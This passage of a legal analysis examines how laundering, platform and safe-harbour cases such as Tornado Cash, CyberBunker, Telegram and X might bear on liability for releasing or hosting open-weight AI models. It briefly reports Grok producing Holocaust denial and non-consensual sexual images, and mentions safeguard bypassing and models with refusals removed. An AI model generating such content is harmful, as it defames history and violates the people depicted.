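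Pertsev pointed to two safeguards. One let users prove where their money came from, but a thief could decline to use it. The other was the Chainalysis screening, which a thief could defeat by sending the money through one extra address, and Pertsev admitted he had known it would not stop hackers. Open-weight developers also publish safeguards that they know a determined criminal can remove, and a court that applied the Dutch judges' reasoning could treat those safeguards as no evidence of good faith. A general-purpose developer could answer that its model's refusals do stop casual misuse, whereas the judges thought Tornado Cash's safeguards did nothing to hinder criminals.

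The judges also denied Pertsev the Dutch protection for intermediaries who carry or store other people's data. They said that writing software and offering it to the public did not make him a provider of a communication service.

Dutch lawyers have criticised the judgment because, according to Bijzonderstrafrecht.nl's *Kritiek op vonnis in de Tornado Cash-zaak*, the court left open how specific Pertsev's knowledge had to be and how it related in time to his acts. The criticism is fair, since some of the evidence of his knowledge comes from 2022, long after he had written the pool contracts. The judges connected the two partly by treating everything he did until his arrest as a single course of conduct. A developer who published one model and then stopped would have no such course of conduct.

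Pertsev's appeal lawyer, Judith de Boer, makes a broader objection. At a 2026 conference, she asked whether someone who cannot change a program should answer "in eternity" for what others do with it, and compared the court's reasoning to blaming a car manufacturer for a getaway. Pertsev left detention in early 2025 to prepare his appeal. DeFi Education Fund's *Can Code Commit a Crime?* reports that the appeal court in 's-Hertogenbosch had set no hearing date by mid-2026, and that the conference's moderator hoped for a hearing in 2027.

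Even if the judgment survives, prosecuting an AI developer would be harder for two reasons. First, a mixer's only function is to conceal the origin of money, which is the criminal act in Dutch law, so in describing what the program did, the judges described a crime. A general-purpose model has many uses, and breaking into a hospital network is something a user does with it. Second, prosecutors would need evidence of how much of the use was criminal. Investigators used the ledger to trace 36 thefts into the pools, but no comparable record exists for copies of a model running on private machines.

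### Code that nobody owns

The most favourable ruling for the loss-of-control argument came in a civil case. In August 2022 the Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, making it illegal for Americans to use it. Six users sued, and on 26 November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled for them in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The sanctions statute lets the Treasury block foreigners' property, and the judges did not consider the unchangeable pool contracts to be property, as Levin, McDonald and colleagues explain in *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer*.

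The judges reasoned that nobody can own something if nobody can exclude others from it. They noted that the North Korean thieves could still withdraw their money despite the sanctions, according to extracts published by the technology writer Molly White. The Treasury's own definition of property did not help its case either, because everything it listed, from mortgages to merchandise, could be owned, as Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, pointed out. The government later lifted the sanctions, according to Willkie (2025).

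*Van Loon* did not help Storm avoid trial because it concerns the status of the contracts and leaves open the responsibility of the people who wrote them. Even as a ruling about property, it would not apply neatly to weights, which are much more like a leaked recording than a contract on a shared ledger. Developers commonly attach licences to their models and claim rights in them, and anyone who holds a copy can keep others from using that copy.

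The ruling makes it legally safest for developers to build contracts that nobody can repair. Bloomberg Law's *'Smart Contracts' Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* observes that developers who keep the power to upgrade their contracts may bring them back within the Treasury's reach.

### Protecting developers who never hold the money

Supporters of Storm and Samourai want Congress to settle the matter by statute. The best-known proposal, the Blockchain Regulatory Certainty Act, would prevent "non-controlling" developers from being treated as money transmitters merely for publishing software or supplying tools with which people hold their own assets. A developer is non-controlling, roughly, if it has neither the legal right nor the independent ability to move users' assets without someone else's approval. The House of Representatives passed a version in July 2025 as part of the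 CLARITY Act, a larger bill on cryptocurrency markets. That bill then went to the Senate, which may have acted on it since. If it does not become law before the present Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Another proposal would rewrite section 1960 to cover only businesses that control their customers' money.

This rule would be hard to apply to model weights. In finance, a court can ask whether a developer could have moved a particular customer's coins, but a model has no equivalent of those coins. If control means the power to stop someone from running a downloaded copy, no weight distributor has it, and the rule would protect the extortionists' supplier in release C as well as the hospital's supplier. It would therefore need an exception for people who intend to help criminals, and with that exception it would add little to American accomplice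 law.

A narrower version would be more useful. The cryptocurrency bills mainly settle who has to register as a money transmitter. An AI statute could likewise limit duties to identify users, watch their activity or close their accounts to companies that run a model for others, since nobody could comply with those duties for a published file. Developers would still be answerable for what they can do, which is to test the model and decide whether to release it. A hosting site would need a separate rule because it can still stop supplying the file.

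### Is giving up control itself the wrong?

Prosecutors have never charged a Tornado Cash founder simply for the May 2020 ceremony. Klein told Failla that the government had not called the service criminal at its inception, and the American case is about what Storm did afterwards. The Dutch judges came closer, listing the ceremony among the steps that made users harder to trace and holding that an unstoppable design was no excuse. But they convicted Pertsev of laundering and treated the design as part of the evidence. Arguing that publishing weights is criminal because it is irreversible would go further than that judgment did.

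A developer that cannot control its weights after release can still be answerable for publishing them. A court would not blame a man who pushed a boulder down a hill for failing to stop it halfway, but it would ask what he could see at the bottom when he pushed it. For weights, the equivalent question is what the developer knew when it published them. In release B, the company has read the police reports before publishing, so losing control afterwards cannot excuse it. Its knowledge would not establish the purpose that American accomplice law requires, but a court that applied the Dutch test could ask whether the company had accepted a significant chance of more attacks, and the company would have difficulty denying it on these facts.

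Between releases A and B, the company will probably do ordinary maintenance, such as correcting errors in the instructions, answering technical questions and keeping the download page up. If the police reports arrive during those months, Arad's theory would make each of these steps suspect, however many honest users benefited. Failla's doubts about the theory are the developer's best protection. If the theory prevails on appeal, a cautious lawyer would tell a developer to publish the weights and have nothing more to do with them. Users would then lose the safety fixes and the address for reporting abuse.

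## Punishing operators who fail to police their users

Arad, the prosecutor in the Storm case, built his argument on improvements that Storm made while thieves were using Tornado Cash. Prosecutors in Germany and France have also pursued operators for failures such as not removing illegal offers or not answering the police. These cases are harder to make because criminal law rarely punishes inaction, and under the American rulings on gun makers and internet providers, a failure to act is weak evidence of helping. In one large German case, prosecutors avoided the problem by charging the operators with belonging to a criminal organisation. Germany and France have also created platform offences, which punish running a service that enables illegal dealings, without requiring proof that the operator was an accomplice to each deal.

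### CyberBunker

Around 2000, a Dutchman began renting out servers in a former NATO bunker in the Netherlands. After a fire there exposed an ecstasy laboratory, he moved the business to another old bunker in western Germany. The business, called CyberBunker, promised to host anything except child abuse images and terrorism. Customers gave no names and paid more than 90 per cent of the rent in bitcoin. Every offer included a "stay online policy, no matter what!" Most of the rented space served criminals. One customer ran Wall Street Market, which by the end of 2017 was the second-largest darknet market in the world. Police raided the bunker in September 2019.

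In December 2021, a court in Trier convicted eight people of belonging to a criminal organisation. It sentenced the founder to five years and nine months in prison and the others to between one year, suspended, and four years and three months. But it acquitted all eight of aiding the more than 240,000 crimes that people had committed through the hosted sites, nearly all of them drug sales on Wall Street Market. Both sides appealed, and in BGH (2023) the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest criminal court, upheld the convictions and the acquittals.

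The acquittals depended on what the operators knew. Under German law, a helper need not want a crime to succeed, as long as he thinks it possible and accepts it, much as in the Dutch case against Pertsev. But he must have what the judges and *Doppelter Gehilfenvorsatz bei Bereitstellen von IT-Infrastruktur für Betreiber illegaler Handelsplattformen im Internet* (Safferling, 2023) call a double intent, covering both the help and the crime it serves. He need not know the details of the crime, but he must have some idea of what kind of wrong it is and what it is aimed at. CyberBunker's staff knew that most customers were doing something illegal and didn't care what. They could have looked inside the servers, but the Trier court found no evidence that they did. The judges held that a willingness to help anybody commit any crime was too vague to meet the intent requirement. The defendants learned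 about Wall Street Market only after police seized a server in May 2019. The last drug sale in the indictment had already taken place by then, and later knowledge cannot turn earlier help into aiding.

The convictions rested on how the group responded when it learned of abuse. It had set up email addresses for abuse reports to make the business look respectable, but left about 80 per cent of the messages unread. Staff usually ignored the rest. Sometimes they told the complainant that the abuse would stop, but told the customer that they would try to keep him online and offered him a paid "stealth" service to hide his address. They ignored police requests or answered them late on purpose. When one request revealed a drug market, the founder destroyed the server's hard disk.

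According to the judges, anyone who keeps hosting a site after learning of a particular crime on it, and helps the customer avoid the police, is aiding that crime. CyberBunker had made this part of its business model, so the group was an organisation directed at committing crimes. Members who knew the model and worked for the group were guilty, even though prosecutors could not tie any of them to a charged drug sale.

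The founder argued that renting out servers was an ordinary, neutral service. German courts protect everyday professional services unless the provider knows that the customer's only aim is to commit a crime, or sees so high a risk of crime that he has in effect taken the side of someone evidently bent on it. The judges held that CyberBunker's service was not neutral to begin with, because it sold concealment along with storage to customers whom lawful hosts had turned away. The European Union's exemption for hosting companies did not protect the group, partly for the same reason.

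By this reasoning, a site that stores thousands of AI models is not an accomplice just because it knows that some downloaders are criminals. Its position changes when a credible report identifies a file and the crime people are committing with it. Even then, a site that prohibits malicious models but handles complaints slowly has little in common with a group that promised customers it would always ignore complaints.

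### Germany's platform offence

German prosecutors asked the Federal Court of Justice to convict the CyberBunker group of aiding the drug sales as well. The judges saw no reason to relax the rules on intent for internet crime. They called that a matter for the legislature, which had recently acted by adding section 127 to the Criminal Code. The section took effect on 1 October 2021, too late to apply to CyberBunker.

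Section 127 punishes anyone who operates an online trading platform whose purpose is to enable or promote certain crimes. These include all the most serious offences and a list of lesser ones, among them computer crimes. A trading platform is any virtual infrastructure, on the open internet or behind access controls, where people can offer or exchange goods, services or content. The maximum sentence is five years. Someone who runs the platform as a business or as part of a gang faces six months to ten years, and the minimum rises to one year if the operator knows or intends that the platform serves the most serious crimes.

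A prosecutor no longer has to show that the operator of a drug market had any particular sale in mind. It is enough to prove what the market was for, and its product categories, rules and advertising can be evidence of that. The government's bill (Bundestag, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Strafgesetzbuches*) would also have punished people who supplied servers for such platforms, but the legislature left that part out. To be liable for hosting such a platform, the operators of a data centre like CyberBunker would still have to be accomplices, though they could now be accomplices to the platform offence. Knowing what kind of site they were hosting would probably be enough.

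German scholars disagree about whether the country needed the offence in section 127. Mark Zöller, a professor of criminal law in Munich, contends that the existing law had no gap, and his *Die Strafbarkeit des Betreibens krimineller Handelsplattformen im Internet* (2021) also criticises how the legislature drafted the offence. The CyberBunker acquittals weaken his argument, because the judges found that indifference to unknown crimes did not amount to aiding and cited the legislature's account of the same gap. But the court gave seven of the eight defendants unsuspended prison terms without applying section 127.

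In a statement on the bill for the Bundestag, Eisele approved of one limit, which excludes platforms that do not exist for crime but are exploited by some users. He considered running such a platform neutral help that does not deserve punishment. That limit would protect a general hosting site for AI models, even one that holds many models with their refusals removed, but not a site set up for criminals to swap models tuned for fraud. A developer that only publishes weights does not run a trading platform.

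### The French platform offence

France created its own platform offence, article 323-3-2 of the Penal Code, in January 2023. A prosecutor has to prove that the operator knowingly allowed people to use its platform to transfer manifestly illegal products, content or services. The prosecutor must also prove that the operator either admitted only users who hide their connections, as markets on the Tor network do, or neglected certain legal duties.

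Mullenex (2026) lists those duties in *Article 323-3-2 of the French Criminal Code*. A platform must preserve certain data about its users, publish reports on its moderation, give people a way to report illegal content and notify the authorities when it suspects certain crimes. The duty to preserve data comes from French law, and the others come from the EU's Digital Services Act. The legislature tied these EU duties to the offence in its 2025 law against drug trafficking, through *Amendement No 880 (Rect)*, which Pauget presented as a clarification.

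The amendment that proposed the offence to the Assemblée nationale set a maximum sentence of five years in prison and a €150,000 fine. In 2024 an operator who acted as part of an organised gang faced up to ten years and €500,000. The same article covers people who offer escrow for illegal sales.

The German offence depends on a platform's purpose, while the French one depends on how the operator runs it. A popular messaging app that drug dealers have overrun would therefore fall outside section 127 but might fall within article 323-3-2. The French wording leaves open how much the operator has to know. If "knowingly" requires awareness of particular illegal sales, the offence adds little to French accomplice law, which already punishes knowing help. If a general awareness that dealers use the app is enough, the operator of almost any large service meets the knowledge requirement, and its liability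 depends on whether it has met its duties.

### Telegram

French police arrested Pavel Durov, the founder and chief executive of the messaging app Telegram, at Le Bourget airport near Paris on 24 August 2024. They held him for 96 hours before transferring him to court, Fortune (2024) reported. Judges then placed him under formal investigation, the French step closest to an indictment. They set bail at €5 million and barred him from leaving the country.

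The most serious allegation was complicity in the platform offence as part of an organised gang. The judges were also investigating him for complicity in users' crimes, including distributing child abuse images, drug dealing and fraud, and for refusing to give the authorities information they needed for lawful wiretaps. Some lesser allegations were that Telegram had supplied encryption services without making the declarations French law requires. The Paris prosecutor, Laure Beccuau, said Telegram had almost never responded to judicial requests. Prosecutors also accused it of doing too little to moderate users' posts.

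In a post shortly after his release, Durov called the case misguided and objected that prosecutors were using laws from before the smartphone era to charge a chief executive with other people's crimes. That December, investigating magistrates questioned him about the allegations for the first time. eNCA's *Telegram boss admits 'seriousness' of French allegations* reports that he initially blamed the French authorities for not alerting the company, saying they knew where he was and how to reach him on Telegram. He denied creating the app for criminals but acknowledged that more of them were using it and promised stronger moderation, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Telegram’s Durov questioned in France over alleged illegal content on app* (2025).

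Durov's answer about the missing alerts matters legally. If nobody told Telegram about particular crimes, he was in roughly the same position as CyberBunker's staff before they read their email. If Telegram left thousands of specific police requests unanswered, he was closer to their position after they read it, although Telegram never promised to protect criminals and most of its hundreds of millions of users are not criminals.

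Durov's promises created a different problem for him, because prosecutors can argue that Telegram could have cooperated all along. In September 2024 it changed its terms so that it could give the authorities suspects' phone numbers and internet addresses, and French officials dealing with organised crime told AFP that cooperation had improved since his arrest. Telegram also has access to most conversations on its servers, because it uses end-to-end encryption only when users choose it. Prosecutors could not use such evidence against a developer that only publishes weights.

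The case has moved slowly, and by July 2026 the judges had not sent Durov to trial. His lawyers asked the Paris appeals court to dismiss the charges and challenged the constitutionality of the case. In July 2025 the judges eased his travel restrictions. He was questioned for a third time that month, according to AFP's *Telegram's Durov questioned in France over alleged illegal content on app* (2025). The fourth session, in July 2026, lasted more than six hours. His lawyers said afterwards that nearly two years of investigation had produced no evidence against him, according to *Павел Дуров провёл более шести часов на допросе в парижском суде*, a report by the Moscow radio station Говорит Москва.

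Later the same month Russia issued an international warrant for his arrest. A *Le Figaro* article, republished by ИноСМИ as *Дурова загнали в ловушку* (2026), reports that Russia's security service accuses him of complicity in terrorism through Telegram. The two governments have very different records on free speech, but both accuse him of complicity in what other people did with the app. A state that wants to read private messages or silence a service can use a broad duty to police users as leverage.

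### X and Grok

The Paris prosecutors' office that investigated Durov opened a case against X, Elon Musk's social network, in January 2025. The case began with complaints that X had biased the algorithm that chooses which posts people see. In July 2025 prosecutors asked for access to the algorithm and to data on users' posts. X refused and called the investigation political.

The case then grew to include Grok, the AI system from Musk's company xAI that answers users publicly on X. In November 2025 Grok wrote in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz had been for disinfection. Around the new year it produced thousands of sexual images of real people without their consent. Itmania.hu's *Franciaország nyomozást indít az AI által lemeztelenített nők deepfake-jei ügyében* reports that two members of parliament, Arthur Delaporte and Eric Bothorel, wrote to the prosecutors, who added the images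 to the existing case. Publishing such images is punishable by up to two years in prison and a €60,000 fine.

On 3 February 2026 French police and Europol searched X's Paris offices (Indonesia Tribune, *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk*, 2026). Prosecutors summoned Musk and Linda Yaccarino, the former chief executive of X, for questioning on 20 April. Musk did not appear, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Snubs French in Case Over Grok Sexual Images, AFP Says* (2026). On 7 May prosecutors handed the case to investigating judges and asked them to place Musk, Yaccarino, X Corp, xAI and its holding company under formal investigation. If the suspects ignored a summons, the judges could issue a warrant, which would also place them under formal investigation (Reuters, *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X*, 2026). In a book announced in late August,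 Johanna Brousse, who heads the prosecutors' cybercrime section, was still calling for Musk to be placed under formal investigation, according to Noude's *Elon Musk* (2026).

Only some of the allegations against X concern a failure to police users. Prosecutors accuse it of running an illegal platform as part of an organised gang, and of complicity in possessing and distributing child abuse images. To the extent that these accusations concern what users posted, they resemble those in the Telegram case. The original accusations, of tampering with a data-processing system and extracting data from it, concern X's own conduct towards its users.

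The Holocaust denial and the sexual images differ because Grok produced them. X cannot say that it merely stored somebody else's words, because its sister company built and ran Grok and connected it to the site. A user typed the request, but that did not protect the people who ran Alien Chat in the Chinese case against the app. French prosecutors still have to connect the output to a human decision, since nobody at xAI chose the sentence about Auschwitz. Their best evidence would probably be what the companies knew about Grok's output and how long they let it continue. X was evidently able to restrict the image feature, since it did so in January 2026.

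xAI has published the weights of some older Grok models. If somebody ran one at home and posted its denial of the Holocaust, that person would be the publisher, and xAI would have had no chance to stop the post. The allegations about Grok's output therefore do not carry over to a company that only releases weights. They would apply to anyone who offers a published model to the public as a service, including a small firm that never trained a model of its own.

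The US Justice Department has refused to assist the French investigation, so investigators must rely more on what they seized in Paris and what the companies choose to hand over. An American developer of open-weight models could expect similar protection, at least while the present administration lasts, provided its staff and records stay in the United States; Durov lost any such protection when he landed in France.

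### A duty to act without the means to act

An operator can breach a duty to police its users only if it has some way to police them. A company that runs its own model has several ways to do this, including legal action. Clubic's *Un utilisateur génère des contenus illégaux avec Grok, xAI l'attaque en justice* (2026) reports that in July 2026 xAI sued a user it accused of bypassing Grok's safeguards to make illegal images. If the police give such a company the name of a customer who is writing ransomware and it keeps serving him, its decision looks much like CyberBunker's.

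A hosting site has little power over users, but it can act on a report that identifies a model and explains why distributing it is illegal. The file in release C shows how the French offence might apply. Article 323-3-1 of the Penal Code makes it a crime to supply, without a legitimate reason, a program designed or specially adapted for breaking into computer systems. A model tuned for intrusion and advertised for ransomware attacks could qualify. If the site received a detailed report, had no working system for handling it and knowingly left the file up, a prosecutor could argue that it had allowed the transfer of manifestly illegal content. The graduate student's version would be a much weaker basis for a charge, even with an identical file, because a research purpose can be a legitimate reason. A site that removed every model without refusals that drew a complaint would be safe from prosecution,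 but it would also delete much lawful work.

A duty to prevent misuse makes most sense before a developer releases a model. After release, the developer could not comply with a law requiring it to stop a particular user, but it could still take down its own copy, ask hosting sites to remove theirs, end support for the model and warn likely victims about the attacks to expect.

German product law suggests how a court might treat those remaining steps. In 1990 the Federal Court of Justice largely upheld the convictions of managers at a company whose leather spray had made customers ill. The managers were guilty of causing bodily harm by omission because they knew about the complaints and decided against a recall. A company that puts a dangerous product on the market has to act when it learns of the danger. The comparison is imperfect because the spray injured people who used it as intended,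 and they would probably have heeded a recall, whereas an extortionist will keep the model. A warning to hospitals could still help their security staff prepare for attacks that use the model. Ending support would help much less, since the criminals already have what they need.

None of this settles release B, because the company there publishes a new model after reading the police reports, and a German prosecutor could charge that as ordinary aiding rather than a failure to act. The CyberBunker acquittals would protect the company less than one might expect, because CyberBunker's staff had only a vague idea of their customers' crimes. This company knows the kind of crime and the kind of victim, which may satisfy the German test.

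The company's better defence is the protection for neutral conduct. Unlike CyberBunker, it conceals nothing for criminals, and because it treats every downloader alike, it is hard to argue that it has sided with them. A prosecutor would have to persuade the judges that publishing the successor without new safeguards, after those reports, was no longer ordinary business.

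## Safe harbours for developers and hosting sites

CyberBunker's operators could not use the European Union's exemption for hosting companies, partly because they sold concealment as well as storage. An ordinary hosting company can use it, and a court then doesn't have to decide whether the service was neutral or what the staff intended. American law has comparable rules. Legislators wrote both sets of rules for companies that carry or store what other people provide, so the rules suit a site such as Hugging Face much better than the developers whose models it stores.

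### Section 230 and federal crime

The broadest American safe harbour is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. It bars courts from treating a website as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider". Brown explains that if someone posts a libel on Facebook, the author is responsible and Meta is not. A website does not have to remove anything to keep this protection. In 1997, an appeals court held in a case against America Online that a company keeps it even after a victim complains.

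Section 230 does not affect federal criminal law, so it could not protect Ulbricht or Backpage's executives from federal prosecutors. State prosecutors are in a weaker position because the section overrides conflicting state laws. In December 2016 a Sacramento judge dismissed California's pimping charges against Ferrer, Lacey and Backpage's other founder, James Larkin, ruling that the charges amounted to punishing them for publishing other people's advertisements.

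Congress responded in 2018 with FOSTA, which made it a federal offence to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate someone else's prostitution. The maximum sentence is ten years, or 25 if the operator does this for five or more people or recklessly disregards the fact that the site contributes to sex trafficking. FOSTA also lets states prosecute such conduct and trafficking victims sue. It is the closest American equivalent of the German and French platform offences, but it has had less effect than its sponsors hoped. Federal agents used older laws to shut down Backpage five days before President Trump signed the bill. In 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the offence by reading "promote or facilitate" to mean aiding and abetting.

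FOSTA covers only the sex trade, so a state prosecutor who wanted to charge a hosting site over a user's ransomware model would still have to overcome Section 230.

On 10 August 2026, in *California v. Meta*, the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 is a defence to liability and not an immunity from being sued, so a company that loses on the point early in a case cannot appeal immediately. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) argues that the law's main value lay in ending weak cases early. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, expects small services to suffer along with large ones. Massachusetts's highest court allowed Meta an immediate appeal under state procedure but ruled that Section 230 did not bar the state's claims, according to the opinion in Meta's *Appendix to Extension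 Application* (2026). A site with a few dozen employees may worry more about the cost of getting a ruling than about its outcome.

### The copyright rule

Copyright has its own safe harbour, section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. A site that stores users' files can avoid liability for their infringements if it removes material when the owner complains, and if it adopts and reasonably applies a policy of cutting off repeat infringers. The Congressional Research Service notes that the scheme is optional, and that a company outside it is not automatically liable. For example, Cox lost the safe harbour years before the Supreme Court's ruling because it had no reasonable policy on repeat infringers, but it still won because it had not intended anyone to infringe.

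Sotomayor feared that companies would stop complying with section 512 after *Cox*. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers* predicts that most will keep complying. The section also covers claims that a site itself copied or distributed a work, which *Cox* did not address. A site that complies also has a better chance of ending a lawsuit before trial.

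If a developer complained under section 512 that the modified file in release C infringed the copyright in its original model, the complaint would often fail. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found that 61.4 per cent had permissive licences, which let anyone alter and republish the file. Only 21.2 per cent came with an acceptable use policy, and downloaders may never have agreed to it. Copyright may not protect weights at all, because it requires a human author. If the complaint failed, the developer would have to rely on the hosting site's own rules.

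### The European exemption

The EU's safe-harbour rules are in Articles 4 to 8 of the Digital Services Act. Article 4 protects companies that merely transmit data, and Article 5 protects those that make temporary copies to speed up transmission. Under Article 6, a company that stores information at a user's request is not liable for it if the company does not actually know of the illegal content, or if it acts quickly to remove the content once it knows. For damages claims, knowing facts that make the illegality apparent also counts as knowledge. Article 7 lets companies look for illegal content voluntarily without losing protection for that reason alone, and Article 8 forbids governments to make them monitor everything.

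Article 6 protects against criminal as well as civil liability, while Section 230 does not protect against federal criminal charges. But a company can lose its Article 6 protection by ignoring a complaint. Under Article 16, a notice gives the company actual knowledge if a diligent company could see from it, without detailed legal analysis, that the content is illegal.

A site can also lose the exemption by playing an "active role", meaning one that gives it knowledge of, or control over, what users upload. The Court of Justice of the European Union set out this test in 2021, in joined cases against YouTube and Cyando, a file-storage company that paid users according to how often others downloaded their files. The court did not consider a search box, automatic indexing or recommendations enough to make an operator's role active. Nor was it enough for an operator to know in general that some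 users broke the law; it had to know of specific illegal acts. However, an operator that offered tools intended for illegal sharing, or knowingly promoted such sharing, could itself be infringing copyright. The US Supreme Court took a similar position in *Grokster* and *Cox*.

In December 2025 the same court decided a case in which the victim still had a claim even though notice and removal had worked as intended. An anonymous user of Russmedia's Romanian classifieds site had posted an advertisement falsely offering a woman's sexual services, with her photographs and telephone number. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had copied it. According to SCL's *ECJ rules online marketplaces are responsible for personal data in user ads*, a Romanian court awarded her €7,000, but an appeal court reversed the award because the site was only a host.

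The Court of Justice of the European Union (2025) held that Russmedia was a "controller" of the personal data in its users' advertisements, so the company itself had duties under the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation. It had to identify advertisements containing sensitive data before publishing them, and check that the advertiser was the person shown or had that person's explicit consent. Heuking's *CJEU denies hosting safe harbour for GDPR infringements* (2026) explains that the hosting exemption does not protect against such claims. Wilson Sonsini's *CJEU Rules on Online Marketplaces Liability for User Content Under the GDPR* (2025) calls the ruling a departure from long-standing case law.

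Lawyers dispute how far the Russmedia ruling reaches, as Woods (2025) notes. A commentary on LexBlog warns against extending it to all personal data, since the judges emphasised how sensitive the information in the case was and looked closely at how Russmedia ran its site. Even on that narrow reading, the ruling could matter to sites that store models built to depict real people. In December 2024 the EU's data protection authorities said that a model designed to supply personal data about the people in its training set cannot count as anonymous. If a user uploads a model made to produce pornographic images of a named woman, the hosting site may have had a duty to check for her consent, and removing the file promptly would not excuse a failure to do so.

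### How criminal courts treated the shields

Felix Somm ran the German subsidiary of CompuServe, an American online service. Its customers could reach discussion groups on the parent company's computers in Ohio, some of which contained child abuse images and other illegal pornography. In May 1998 a Munich court convicted him of helping to distribute this material and gave him a two-year suspended sentence, although prosecutors had by then asked for an acquittal. A higher court reversed the conviction in November 1999. The subsidiary had only provided the connection, and Somm had asked the parent company to block the groups but could not remove them himself.

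In 2006 pupils at a school in Turin uploaded a video to Google showing them bullying a disabled classmate. Google removed it about two months later, within hours of hearing from the police. In 2010 a Milan judge convicted three Google executives, none of whom had seen the video, of a criminal breach of privacy law and gave them suspended six-month sentences. An appeal court acquitted them in 2012, and Italy's highest court upheld the acquittals in 2013, reasoning that the person who uploaded the video, not Google, controlled the personal data in it. *Russmedia* weakens that reasoning, although it concerned civil damages and does not make a manager personally guilty of a crime.

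In 2009 a Stockholm court sentenced three founders of the Pirate Bay, a Swedish site, and a businessman who had financed it to a year in prison each for assisting copyright infringement. The site stored small files that told users' computers where to find pieces of films and music, but not the works themselves. Rights holders complained repeatedly, and the operators published mocking replies. The court held that the defendants had lost the legal exemption for hosts because they knew that pirated works were available through the site and did nothing. An appeal court shortened three of the sentences to between four and ten months. A site that stores models could not expect to escape liability merely because the crimes happen on users' machines.

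Megaupload, founded by Kim Dotcom, is a harder case because it did respond to complaints. Its users uploaded files and shared links to them. American prosecutors charged Dotcom and his colleagues in 2012, alleging that the company answered copyright owners' complaints by disabling the reported link but keeping the file, which people could still download through other links. They also alleged that Megaupload paid users who uploaded popular files. According to the Courts of New Zealand's *Dotcom v Minister of Justice & Anor* (2026), the United States claims that the business earned more than $175 million and cost copyright owners at least $500 million.

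Dotcom's defenders say that section 512 protected the company. Prosecutors reply that it limits damages and injunctions but has no effect on a criminal charge, and its wording suggests the same. No American jury has heard the case. Two of Dotcom's partners pleaded guilty in New Zealand and received prison sentences there in 2023. Dotcom has fought extradition since police raided his Auckland mansion in 2012. New Zealand's Supreme Court found him eligible for extradition in 2020, and the justice minister ordered it in August 2024. The Court of Appeal rejected his challenge to that order on 1 July 2026, while he remained on bail (Pal, 2026, *Kim Dotcom loses latest appeal against extradition to US from New Zealand*). He then asked the Supreme Court for leave to appeal (Courts of New Zealand, 2026, *Kim Dotcom v Minister of Justice and Commissioner of Police*).

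### Whose information is a model?

A developer that publishes its own model differs from all these defendants because it chose the training data, trained the model and uploaded the file. Section 230 covers information that somebody else provided. The statute treats anyone responsible for creating information "in whole or in part" as its provider, a definition that *Generative AI Will Break the Internet* quotes. This weakens any argument that the model merely condenses text by millions of other people. Courts usually ask whether the defendant contributed materially to what made the content unlawful, and training is hardly neutral when the complaint is that the model can write ransomware.

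A better argument for the developer is that the harmful words or images come from the user who asked for them. American courts have begun to consider this argument in cases about models that companies run themselves. In *Bouck v. Meta*, scammers had used Meta's advertising software, which includes a generative model, to promote worthless Chinese shares. In March 2026 the judge refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. He reasoned that the scammers supplied the idea, but Meta's software allegedly wrote some of the false statements. On the same day he dismissed a companion case, *Suddeth v. Meta*, in which the plaintiffs alleged only that Meta's algorithms had spread the scammers' advertisements.

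Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, says one could read *Bouck* to mean that Section 230 rarely covers anything new that a model writes. The ruling did little for the victims, because in June the judge dismissed their case under securities law. He reasoned that if Meta had helped write the false statements, the victims were really suing over securities fraud, and a federal statute bars such claims under state law.

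OpenAI did not invoke Section 230 when a radio host sued it because ChatGPT had falsely linked him to embezzlement, and it won on ordinary defamation law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* suggests that OpenAI did not want to risk an unfavourable ruling on the section. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) finds courts increasingly reluctant to apply it to generative AI, at least when deciding whether a case can go ahead. A Munich court issued an injunction against Google over AI summaries that falsely tied two publishers to scams, and treated the summaries as Google's own content, Techdirt reported in July 2026.

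These rulings don't transfer directly to open weights. When a user runs a downloaded model, the developer generates nothing, so it has less need to argue about who wrote the output. A plaintiff or prosecutor would instead challenge how the developer trained and released the model, and Section 230 offers little protection for those acts because they are the developer's own.

A pending lawsuit may produce the first ruling on this. In the summer of 2026, plaintiffs in a California class action against xAI added the image-model publisher Stability AI as a defendant. Their lawyers, Lieff Cabraser, allege that Stability AI trained its open-weight models on child abuse images and released them without adequate safeguards, and that other people then built "nudify" apps on them. *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (Huo, 2026) reports that the new plaintiffs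 say the two companies' tools produced sexual images of them as children. The court has not yet tested these allegations, but the claim against Stability AI concerns training and release, which an open-weight developer always does itself.

European law reaches the same result more directly. Article 6 of the Digital Services Act protects hosts from liability for information stored at a user's request. When a developer uploads a model to Hugging Face, the developer is the user, so Article 6 does not protect them. The Dutch judges refused Pertsev similar protection for much the same reason.

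The modifier in release C has no better claim to a safe harbour than the developer, since he made the part of the file that matters. Someone who reposts that file unchanged may have a claim in the United States, because Section 230 protects users of websites as well as their owners. Section 230 would not protect the reposter from federal prosecution.

### Reporting a model to Hugging Face or Civitai

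Hugging Face's content policy forbids the malicious code described earlier and sexual material involving minors, and visitors can report a model from its page. Moderators can ask the uploader to change the model, restrict access or remove it. Civitai, a site mainly for image models, also forbids sexual content involving minors. In 2025 it banned models made to depict real people, citing new laws and pressure from payment companies, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. Payment companies can impose their terms without proving anything in court, so they may influence such sites more than prosecutors do.

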